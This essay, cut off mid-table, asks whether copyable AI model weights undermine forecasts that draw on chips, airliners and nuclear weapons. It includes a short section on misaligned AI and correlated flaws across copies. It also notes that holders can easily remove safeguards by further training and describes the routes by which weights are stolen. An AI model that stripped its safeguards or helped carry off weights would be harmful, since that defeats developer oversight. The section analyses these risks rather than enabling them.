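# Copyable model weights and the comparison of AI with physical strategic industries

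## The argument that AI differs because its product can be copied

Forecasters often use older industries to estimate how many organisations will lead in advanced AI. Chipmaking, aircraft manufacture and nuclear weapons required enormous spending before producing anything, drew close government attention, and ended up with very few producers. If AI resembles them, only a handful of organisations will lead it. A common objection is that AI's product is a computer file. A thief, a careless employee or the developer itself can pass on a copy of a trained model, whereas nobody can duplicate a chip factory or a warhead overnight. On this view, forecasts based on heavy industry underestimate the number of leading organisations.

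### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until the model has learned patterns that nobody programmed. The finished model consists of the weights, which store what it has learned, and the code that runs them.

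Training is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running a model to get output, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. A single answer costs little, but the total cost grows with use. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million and that serving ChatGPT's 900 million users costs perhaps $5 billion. Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

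Economists call a good non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. Model weights are non-rival, like a recipe, but the chips that run them are not. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall these open-weight models after release, and users can run them outside any monitored environment.

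### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the likely outcome of a new one. In the method Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will help or hinder the new case.

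The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky underlies the method, illustrated it with one of his own projects. His team was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members guessed it would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent of them had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

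The method depends on the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable, and concedes that this is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. The method will also miss an outcome that has no precedent. In remarks that Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces, Kahneman said that no single class is the right one and that a forecaster should look at several.

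The past cases and the new case must also be measured in the same unit. This requirement is easy to miss in the curriculum story because Kahneman's team wanted to know how many years it would need, and the expert remembered past projects in years. When counting aircraft makers, the unit is the producer. The matching unit in AI is much less obvious, because one organisation may train a model and a thousand others may hold copies of it.

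### Why forecasters turn to capital-intensive industries

Heavy industry is attractive mostly because of its cost structure. When firms must spend a lot up front but little on each additional sale, the largest firm can spread its initial spending over the most customers and undercut the rest. In the extreme case, the industry is a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply any quantity more cheaply than two firms sharing the output. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a single factory able to make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be wasteful, and competition would push prices too low for either to recover the cost of building.

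AI appears to be an industry that favours a few large firms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the market's concentration to high barriers to entry, above all up-front investment, and to economies of scale that favour whoever already has the most customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared AI with cloud computing in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that cloud computing has "three, maybe four" players because entry takes so much capital and expertise, and that AI will have about the same number. The Next Platform (2026), a trade publication, likens the large cloud companies that design their own AI chips to the makers of minicomputers and Unix systems in earlier decades, such as Digital Equipment and Sun Microsystems.

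The other similarity is that governments treated aircraft, chips and nuclear weapons as matters of national power, and they increasingly treat AI the same way. This is why the comparison includes nuclear weapons, even though nobody sells them on a market and cost curves have little to do with how many states have them.

Goldstein and Salib criticize the cost argument without relying on copying. They point out that airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low running costs but turned out not to be natural monopolies. In their view, whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on the ratio of fixed costs to total demand, and a $1 billion training run is small compared with a market worth many times that. They add that a few months after a leading model appears, training one nearly as good costs a fraction as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over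 $5 million on the training run for its V3 model, which far outperformed GPT-4, although that figure excludes earlier research.

Events have already counted against one forecast of concentration. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall that in September 2023 they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead. A year later, 14 companies had produced models that beat the original GPT-4. The leaders had also moved beyond it by then, so this is better evidence of how fast followers arrive than of how many organisations are at the frontier, the highest level of capability reached at a given time. It also concerns organisations that produce their own models. The objection from copying is a separate argument, and whether it is right does not depend on training costs.

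### The objection in five steps

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody can cheaply duplicate the finished products of chipmaking, aircraft manufacture or the nuclear weapons industry.
2. Anyone with access to trained weights can duplicate them cheaply.
3. A copy of the weights gives its holder a working capability.
4. A holder with a working capability adds to the number of lineages, meaning separate families of models.
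5. Therefore reference classes drawn from hardware industries yield counts that are too low.

The conclusion needs all four premises above, which are not equally secure and are tested separately below. The claim that weights are cheap to copy is close to a plain fact about files. The claim about physical products is true of a fab or a warhead, but a design for either is information and can leak. The claim that a copy confers capability leaves out the chips that the holder needs to run it. The claim about lineages relies on a less obvious inference, from the number of parties who have something to the number of different things they have.

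Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, support the first two premises by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is relatively easy to notice, and many countries' intelligence agencies watch for it, but once a developer has openly released a model, very little can stop its spread. Klyman and Piliero also identify one similarity that favours control, because both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI needs advanced chips.

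### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

The two sides disagree about how much those physical inputs matter. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make the strongest published case against the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. Their argument depends on excludability, the extent to which someone who controls a resource can keep others from getting it. A nuclear chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, so a group of states can decide who gets them. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They write that AI "has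 no equivalent excludable input".

Horowitz and Kahn consider chips as a candidate and reject them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But according to reports they cite, smugglers have carried large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up in time. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. The models are software, and their makers have commercial reasons to distribute them widely.

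Another point in the same essay is in tension with the objection from copying. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms its owner's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. If so, a stolen copy of last year's model would not transform its holder's position as a stolen warhead would. They partly offset this point by suggesting that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business, criminal and military uses.

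On the other side, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a national security programme on the nuclear precedent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare present investment in AI with the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Their best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Under it, a state that tries to gain sole control of a vastly superior AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They also recommend non-proliferation, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, and domestic chip manufacturing, to keep a country competitive.

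Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licences, inspections and a record of where each chip is. They argue that computing power closely tracks capability, with a correlation above 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark performance. They also argue that chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that officials can count and trace.

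Hendrycks and colleagues concede nearly everything the objection claims about weights. They write that anyone who has the weights can use and modify the model without the developer's oversight, and that weights that become public are "irreversibly proliferated". Companies can plausibly defend weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but defending them against the most capable states could take years of extreme effort and would cripple the companies. They advise the great powers to give up on being the only state with capable AI and to compete in areas such as chip production, because power will depend both on how good the AI is and on how many chips a country has to run it.

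Both sides accept that weights can be copied, but they disagree about whether anyone can restrict the chips. Smuggling is weaker evidence on this question than it seems, because it moves chips from one owner to another without adding to the world's supply. It shows that chips are imperfectly excludable, but they are still rival goods. Rivalry matters at least as much as excludability when forecasting how many parties can run AI on a large scale.

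*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The standard criticisms it lists include AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature, its general usefulness, and the large role of private firms. Hatz replies that the comparison often serves purposes that do not require close similarity: it provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, warns of policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals discussable. This defence does not cover the inference that there will be few AI powers because there are few nuclear powers. That inference requires the two cases to be alike in whatever kept the number of nuclear powers small.

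### Four things to count

"How many will lead in AI?" has at least four meanings, depending on what one counts. An *independent developer* is an organisation able to train a frontier model from scratch. A *holder* is any party with a working copy of a model's weights, however obtained. An *operator at scale* is a holder with enough computing power to run very many copies at once. A *lineage* is all the models whose weights descend, by copying or further training, from a single training run that started from scratch.

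Suppose a company trains a model, a foreign state steals a copy, and three smaller firms receive copies. Five parties now have the model, but only the company and the state have large data centres, and only the company could have trained it. The table compares this with the situation before the copying and with a case where five organisations each train their own model and have ample chips.

| | Independent developers | Holders | Operators at scale | Lineages |
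|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, before copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One model, five holders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Five models, trained separately | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Copying has multiplied the number of holders by five and doubled the number of operators at scale, but the other two columns are unchanged. The objection's fourth premise, that a new holder adds to the number of lineages, is false here. It could become true only if a holder later changed the model enough for the result to count as a separate lineage, which depends on the test used for shared descent.

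Published figures also differ in what they count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models will exceed given amounts of training computation and assumes that a growing number of developers will train at the largest scales. A stolen copy would not add to that total because it involves no new training run. Amodei's three or four players are companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, applies a concentration index to the organisations that produce frontier models and gets about 490 for 2025. The index is about 5,539 for the countries where those organisations are based, using 23 models from part of 2026. A complete monopoly would score 10,000, so the lower figure corresponds to about twenty developers of equal size and the higher one to fewer than two countries of equal size. Neither figure measures lineages or the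 number of parties holding copies.

### Why the difference matters for misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For anyone worried about such systems, the number of model lineages and the number of holders of the weights affect different dangers.

Copies of a model start with identical weights, so a flaw in one may be present in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a formal result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Suppose each from-scratch training run has a one-in-five chance of producing a hidden flaw, independently of the others. Among five separately trained models, the chance that all are flawed is 1 in 3,125, and the chance that at least one is flawed is about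 67 per cent. If five holders instead use copies of one model, both chances are 20 per cent.

Copying is therefore worse if safety depends on at least one sound system catching the others' failures, and better if one flawed system is enough to cause disaster. In the interview with Patel, Amodei doubted that even three or four separate companies with models "derived from the same thing" would keep one another in check. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites supporting evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A simple count of lineages may thus overstate their variety. An effective number of lineages corrects for this by giving less weight to those that behave alike or that few people use.

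The number of holders matters because each one makes its own decisions. Holders may differ in whether they keep the developer's safeguards, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and inexpensive to remove by further training, and in whether they let the model control machinery or money or only answer questions. If each of five holders has an independent one-in-ten chance of using its model catastrophically, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent, whether the five models belong to one lineage or five.

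## What can and cannot be copied in chipmaking, aircraft and nuclear weapons

The objection's first premise is that nobody can cheaply duplicate a fab, an aircraft or a warhead. Several governments have tried, some with stolen plans and one with captured examples of the product. Their results broadly support the premise, but they also show that plans leak in these industries too and that the cost of a copy depends heavily on who makes it.

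### The copying ratio

A design is information, such as drawings, chemical recipes, software and test results, which a thief can send by email. Know-how is what engineers and technicians have learned to do through practice, and it spreads mostly when those people move. The finished object is the working fab, aircraft or warhead.

The copying ratio is the cost of the second working unit divided by the cost of the first. Suppose that development costs *D*, the plant and tooling cost *P*, and each unit then costs *u* to make. The first unit costs *D + P + u*. Its maker can produce another for *u*, so the maker's copying ratio is

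*u / (D + P + u)*.

A rival with a stolen design is in a different position. The rival still needs a plant and still has to make the unit. The design also replaces only part of the development work. If a share *s* of that work remains to be done, the rival's copying ratio is

*(sD + P + u) / (D + P + u)*.

Even a perfect design, which would bring *s* down to zero, does not reduce *P*.

The three industries differ so much that round figures are enough to compare them. A fab is itself a plant, so *P* drops out and *u* is the cost of the building and its machines. TSMC budgeted more than $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona, or over $20 billion each. Developing a new generation of manufacturing process costs billions more. If that figure is $10 billion, the first fab costs $30 billion and the second $20 billion, a ratio of about 0.67. Copying is also slow. TSMC started building in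 Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, even though it already ran the same process in Taiwan.

Airliners are at the other extreme. By common outside estimates, Boeing spent around $30 billion to develop the 787 and bring it into production. The first delivery came seven years after launch. An airline pays perhaps $150 million for one after discounts. If that price roughly reflects unit cost, the ratio of unit cost to initial spending is about 0.005.

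Warheads are harder to price because governments rarely separate development costs from production costs. The United States spent about $9 billion on its B61-12 bomb, which it finished producing in late 2024, but that total covers both, and the programme refurbished existing bombs. An American government study from the 1960s, on which the National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records, separates them more clearly. It estimated that a reactor and plutonium processing plants would cost $60 million to build, or roughly $600 million in today's money, and about $10 million a year to run. At the planned five to ten weapons a year, the plutonium for each weapon would cost $1 million to $2 million once the plants existed. The ratio is then between 0.016 and 0.032, excluding the workshops that would turn the plutonium into bombs.

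| | First unit, with development and plant | Second unit, same maker | Maker's copying ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab | about $30 billion | about $20 billion | about 0.67 |
| Large airliner | about $30 billion | about $0.15 billion | about 0.005 |
| Plutonium for a warhead (1960s dollars) | $61–62 million | $1–2 million | 0.016–0.032 |

The premise is therefore false for aircraft and warheads when the original maker does the copying, since manufacturers routinely produce duplicates of both. The premise depends on a high ratio for rivals, and the historical cases are the best evidence on that. Most of these cases can be measured only in years and staff, because few of the governments involved published their costs.

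### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The Soviet Union successfully copied the American B-29, then the most advanced bomber in the world. A damaged B-29 landed at Vladivostok in July 1944, and the Soviets soon obtained three more, one of them as wreckage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to copy the aircraft exactly and gave him two years. The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory in February 1947 and flew in May. By 1950 the Soviet air force had deployed more than 270.

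Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another as a reference and flew a third. Researchers cited by CBS News found that staff at 900 factories and institutes worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings.

The Soviet engineers had the parts but still had to learn how to make them. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American dimensions, so for each piece the engineers had to work out whether a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet would be strong enough without making the aircraft too heavy. They kept the aircraft's total weight within one per cent of the target. Chemists analysed unfamiliar plastics and lubricants. The hardest job was copying the system of analogue computers that aimed the guns by remote control, which contained switches and other components that Soviet industry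 had never made.

Tupolev also had advantages that someone who stole only drawings would lack. He could check every copied part against an original. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and already had a suitable substitute for the B-29's engine. Tupolev could also commandeer much of Soviet industry, and Stalin's police chief, Lavrenti Beria, enforced the deadline.

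Copying the B-29 as the Tu-4 therefore saved the Soviet Union years of development but little of the cost of factories and equipment. The United States had spent about $3 billion on the B-29, more than on the atomic bomb, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the Tu-4 as the largest Soviet aviation project up to that time. The design was also soon outdated. In 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters forced the Americans to stop flying B-29s over Korea by day.

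### The spread of the atomic bomb

In June 1945, the month of Stalin's order to Tupolev, the physicist Klaus Fuchs handed a Soviet courier a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb that the United States would soon drop on Nagasaki. Fuchs was a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The bomb worked by implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction begins.

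The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi traced the Soviet effort in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than relying on his own design. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the material from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". His team struggled to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and to set off every charge at the same instant. In 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer had to take charge of production.

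The stolen diagram was still useful because, together with an official American history of the project, it gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. They already knew from the bombing of Japan that a weapon was possible.

Britain had the plans for the bomb, and more than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory when the United States ended cooperation in 1946. In late 1944 planners had expected a postwar atomic research centre to have fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. None of the Los Alamos veterans knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Nobody could stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also changed the core's design twice, so the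 bomb they tested was no longer a copy of the American one.

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled allow a rough comparison:

| Country | Development began | First atomic test | Years | Set out to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
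| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No |

The rival's copying ratio, measured in years, was above one in every case. France seems to have developed its own design, yet it took no longer than Britain, which had a manual and a team of veterans. But these countries differed in wealth and urgency, and each had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start.

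Pakistan obtained help with both material and design. In the early 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to separate the rare isotope a bomb needs. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. The names mattered because Pakistan could buy many components abroad that it could not make. Even so, it did not produce weapon-grade uranium until the first half of the 1980s.

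American officials have also said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had tested successfully. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that the gift, in 1982, included enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but he judges that it did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. An American official quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first attempt will succeed.

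Khan later promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have operated it, and points out that the government had a history of buying advanced weapons that its own forces could not use. Libya gave up the project in 2003 without having built a working enrichment plant.

### Designing a bomb from library books

The 1960s study that gave the plutonium costs was part of the Nth Country Experiment, which tested how far a country could get toward building a nuclear weapon using only open literature. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without using classified information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervisors only in writing so that nobody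 could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

The three physicists chose implosion over a simpler uranium gun, which they said they could have designed much sooner. They finished a design after about three person-years of work and submitted it to a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. When asked whether any three physicists could have done as well, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

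This experiment is the best evidence that a basic bomb design is cheap to produce, even without theft. It is much weaker evidence about the difficulty of building a bomb, because nobody made the device. The report on the experiment also identified plutonium production as the major expense. Three person-years of salaries are trivial next to a $60 million plant, so a free design would hardly have changed the cost of a first bomb.

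### Copying a chip factory

Chipmakers have studied copying systematically because they develop a process in one fab and then have to run it in others. Intel found that yield, the share of chips that work, often fell when engineers moved a process from its development site to another fab and made seemingly harmless improvements.

Intel builds new fabs under a policy called Copy Exactly. A new fab uses the same models of machine as the original, with the same settings and materials, and matches details as small as the routing of pipes. Engineers who want to change something have to show that the change is worth the risk, and then make it at every site. Intel has this policy because even the owner of a process, with all the documents and access to the people who wrote them, does not know which details matter.

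Nuclear weapons are also hard to reproduce from documentation alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an account from the American weapons programme, according to which documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Batches of material vary, suppliers go out of business, and workers learn to bridge gaps in the specifications without recording how.

TSMC had to send people as well as machines to Arizona. In 2023 it postponed production at its first fab there, blaming a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan.

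Outsiders steal chip designs and process recipes. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, the Chinese memory company Fujian Jinhua and three former employees of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary with stealing Micron's memory-chip secrets. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Long before the verdict, the American government had barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Jinhua had built a fab costing more than $5 billion, but losing American equipment and the engineers who serviced it derailed its plans for mass production.

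ChangXin Memory Technologies, another Chinese company, got further. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to it. ChangXin, founded in 2016, had been selling memory chips since about 2019. It also had state funding, imported machines, and technology it had bought legally from a bankrupt German chipmaker, so it is hard to say how much the leak contributed. The two cases suggest that stolen process information is valuable mainly to companies that can equip and staff a fab.

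### Tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi explain the slow spread of the bomb by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. As quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. People acquire it by doing the work or by working beside someone who has. In terms of the copying ratio, tacit knowledge keeps *s* well above zero even when the stolen design is complete.

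Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that the first bomb makers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory's technical staff eventually numbered about 3,000, and most of the unexpected work was engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who described their computer models as approximations that require experienced judgment. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield was within 25 per cent of it.

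Iraq's nuclear weapons program was close to a test of whether a country without experience could buy what it needed to build a bomb. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies, and its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly. After about fifteen years it still had no bomb. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed the reactor that Iraq may have intended to use to produce plutonium.

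The theory has weak points, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only experienced testers can be trusted with warheads supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that designers who favoured a ban also acknowledged the role of tacit knowledge. The Nth Country Experiment is also a problem for the theory, because three newcomers produced a credible design without such experience. The result fits the theory only if the important tacit knowledge lies in manufacturing, or in designs more advanced than a first bomb.

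Livermore's early failures reveal little about how hard it is to copy an existing bomb, because the laboratory deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos. When it opened in 1952, it had access to the explicit knowledge generated at Los Alamos and to the country's stock of plutonium and uranium. Its first two bombs still failed, one so badly that the tower holding it stayed up, and it had no successful test until 1955. These failures show how hard it is to invent a new bomb, even with those resources.

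Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does the job. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it. The record, including Pakistan's success in building a bomb, supports this claim better than the claim that the bomb cannot be copied.

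### Complexity and the limits of espionage

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli accept that tacit knowledge is important but argue that copying weapons used to be easy for an industrial power and has become very hard. Japan's navy mostly sailed British-built warships in 1905, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned battleships faster and larger than Britain's. Germany went from having no significant aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in three years during the 1930s.

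"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" attributes the growing difficulty of copying weapons to their complexity. By its figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. As the number of parts grows, so do the ways they can interfere with one another. Tolerances have also tightened. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

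A country therefore needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and trained workers that let it use foreign knowledge. A century ago, a car factory could supply much of this for aircraft, but little civilian equipment is suitable today. Soviet spies obtained information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. This is a problem of *P* in the copying ratio, and money can sometimes solve it. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines illegally from a Japanese company, with computer controls from Norway.

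Andrea and Mauro Gilli's modern test case is China's J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) draws on their account of Chinese hacking in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and supports their view that stolen blueprints would hardly let a rival build an equally advanced aircraft. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may be out of date, lack technical details or fail to explain how to produce certain materials.

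The Tu-4 does not fit this history neatly. The Gillis put combat aircraft of the 1950s at tens of thousands of components, yet Soviet engineers had measured about 105,000 parts of the B-29, which first flew in 1942. The counts may use different definitions, and a bomber is bigger than a fighter. Still, the Soviet success suggests that the number of parts matters less than whether the copier has an original to work from and an industry not too far behind.

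Political scientists have objected that a determined state will find a way. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli answered that determination cannot shorten the years of practice that some techniques require. He said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Within a few years, however, China was fitting its own engines to the J-20, after roughly four decades of work on such engines. This undermines any prediction of lasting failure, but not the claim that copying takes a long time.

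Another criticism is that the Soviet record is a poor guide to China. *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (The Diplomat, 2020) argues that China's place in global supply chains and university research gives it access to technology that Soviet spies struggled to find. Such access could supply some of the know-how that stolen files leave out. A rival may also not need a copy as good as the original. Gady argued to the Gillis that China can threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier with missiles costing around a million dollars or less. Mauro Gilli called this a valid objection but noted that China builds carriers too. Michael Horowitz, whose case against the nuclear comparison appears above, was one of two scholars who published replies to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

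### How many producers there are

Three companies make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that run computations: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. China's SMIC is some way behind them, and Japan's Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027. Airbus and Boeing make nearly all large airliners. China's COMAC has delivered small numbers of its C919, which relies on Western engines and entered service in 2023, fifteen years after the programme began. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and dismantled them.

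High copying costs only partly explain these numbers. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Nth Country Experiment soon suggested that designing a bomb would not be the obstacle. The number stayed low partly because fissile material is expensive and closely guarded, and partly because many capable states, such as Sweden, decided against building a bomb. For airliners, market size also matters. A third manufacturer with perfect copies of Boeing's drawings could still fail to sell enough aircraft to pay for its factory.

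Far more companies own airliners than can build them. Hundreds of airlines fly Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but buying another 787 brings an airline no closer to being able to build one.

Trained weights have an unusually low copying ratio for a rival as well as for the maker. *D* is the cost of training. The weights are the finished product, already stored as a file, so a thief who takes them doesn't have to repeat the development or build a factory. *P* is close to zero, and *u* is the price of some storage and an internet connection. Running the copy takes chips, which are expensive but far easier to buy or rent than fissile material. Someone who steals only the training code and the lab's notes is much closer to Khariton's position in 1945, because they have an excellent description of something they still have to make.

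## How copies spread: theft, leaks, release and distillation

The objection's second premise, that anyone with access to trained weights can copy them cheaply, is true, but access is hard to get when a developer keeps its weights private. An outsider might steal the weights, receive a leaked copy, download a published model, or train a new model to imitate the original. These routes differ in their track records and in what the recipient gets.

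### The cost of a lawful download

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest known open-weight model. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which for practical purposes are the weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, they come in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight. At that size the weights occupy

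2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive costing a few hundred dollars. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can download it in a little over three hours, and an ordinary home connection a tenth as fast needs about a day and a half.

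Training such a model costs far more. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model learns from. In Kimi K3, only 104 billion parameters are active for any one token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of this size, the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At realistic efficiency, that is around 13 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or $26 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and post-training, so the full cost was probably several times higher.

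Even on the low estimate of training cost, a $200 drive costs less than 0.00001 times as much as the training run. For an airliner, this copying ratio is about 0.005.

Copies can multiply quickly because every recipient can become a supplier. If each holder passed on one copy every three and a half hours, a single copy would become more than 1,000 within a day and a half. In practice, demand limits the spread, because most people have no machine that can run the file.

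### Theft and RAND's five security levels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and get back only the output. Someone who wants the weights has to steal them or persuade an insider to hand them over.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for judging protection against theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 kinds of attack, from hacking to bribery and armed break-in, and estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It defines five security levels, each meant to withstand the corresponding class and all weaker ones.

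| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
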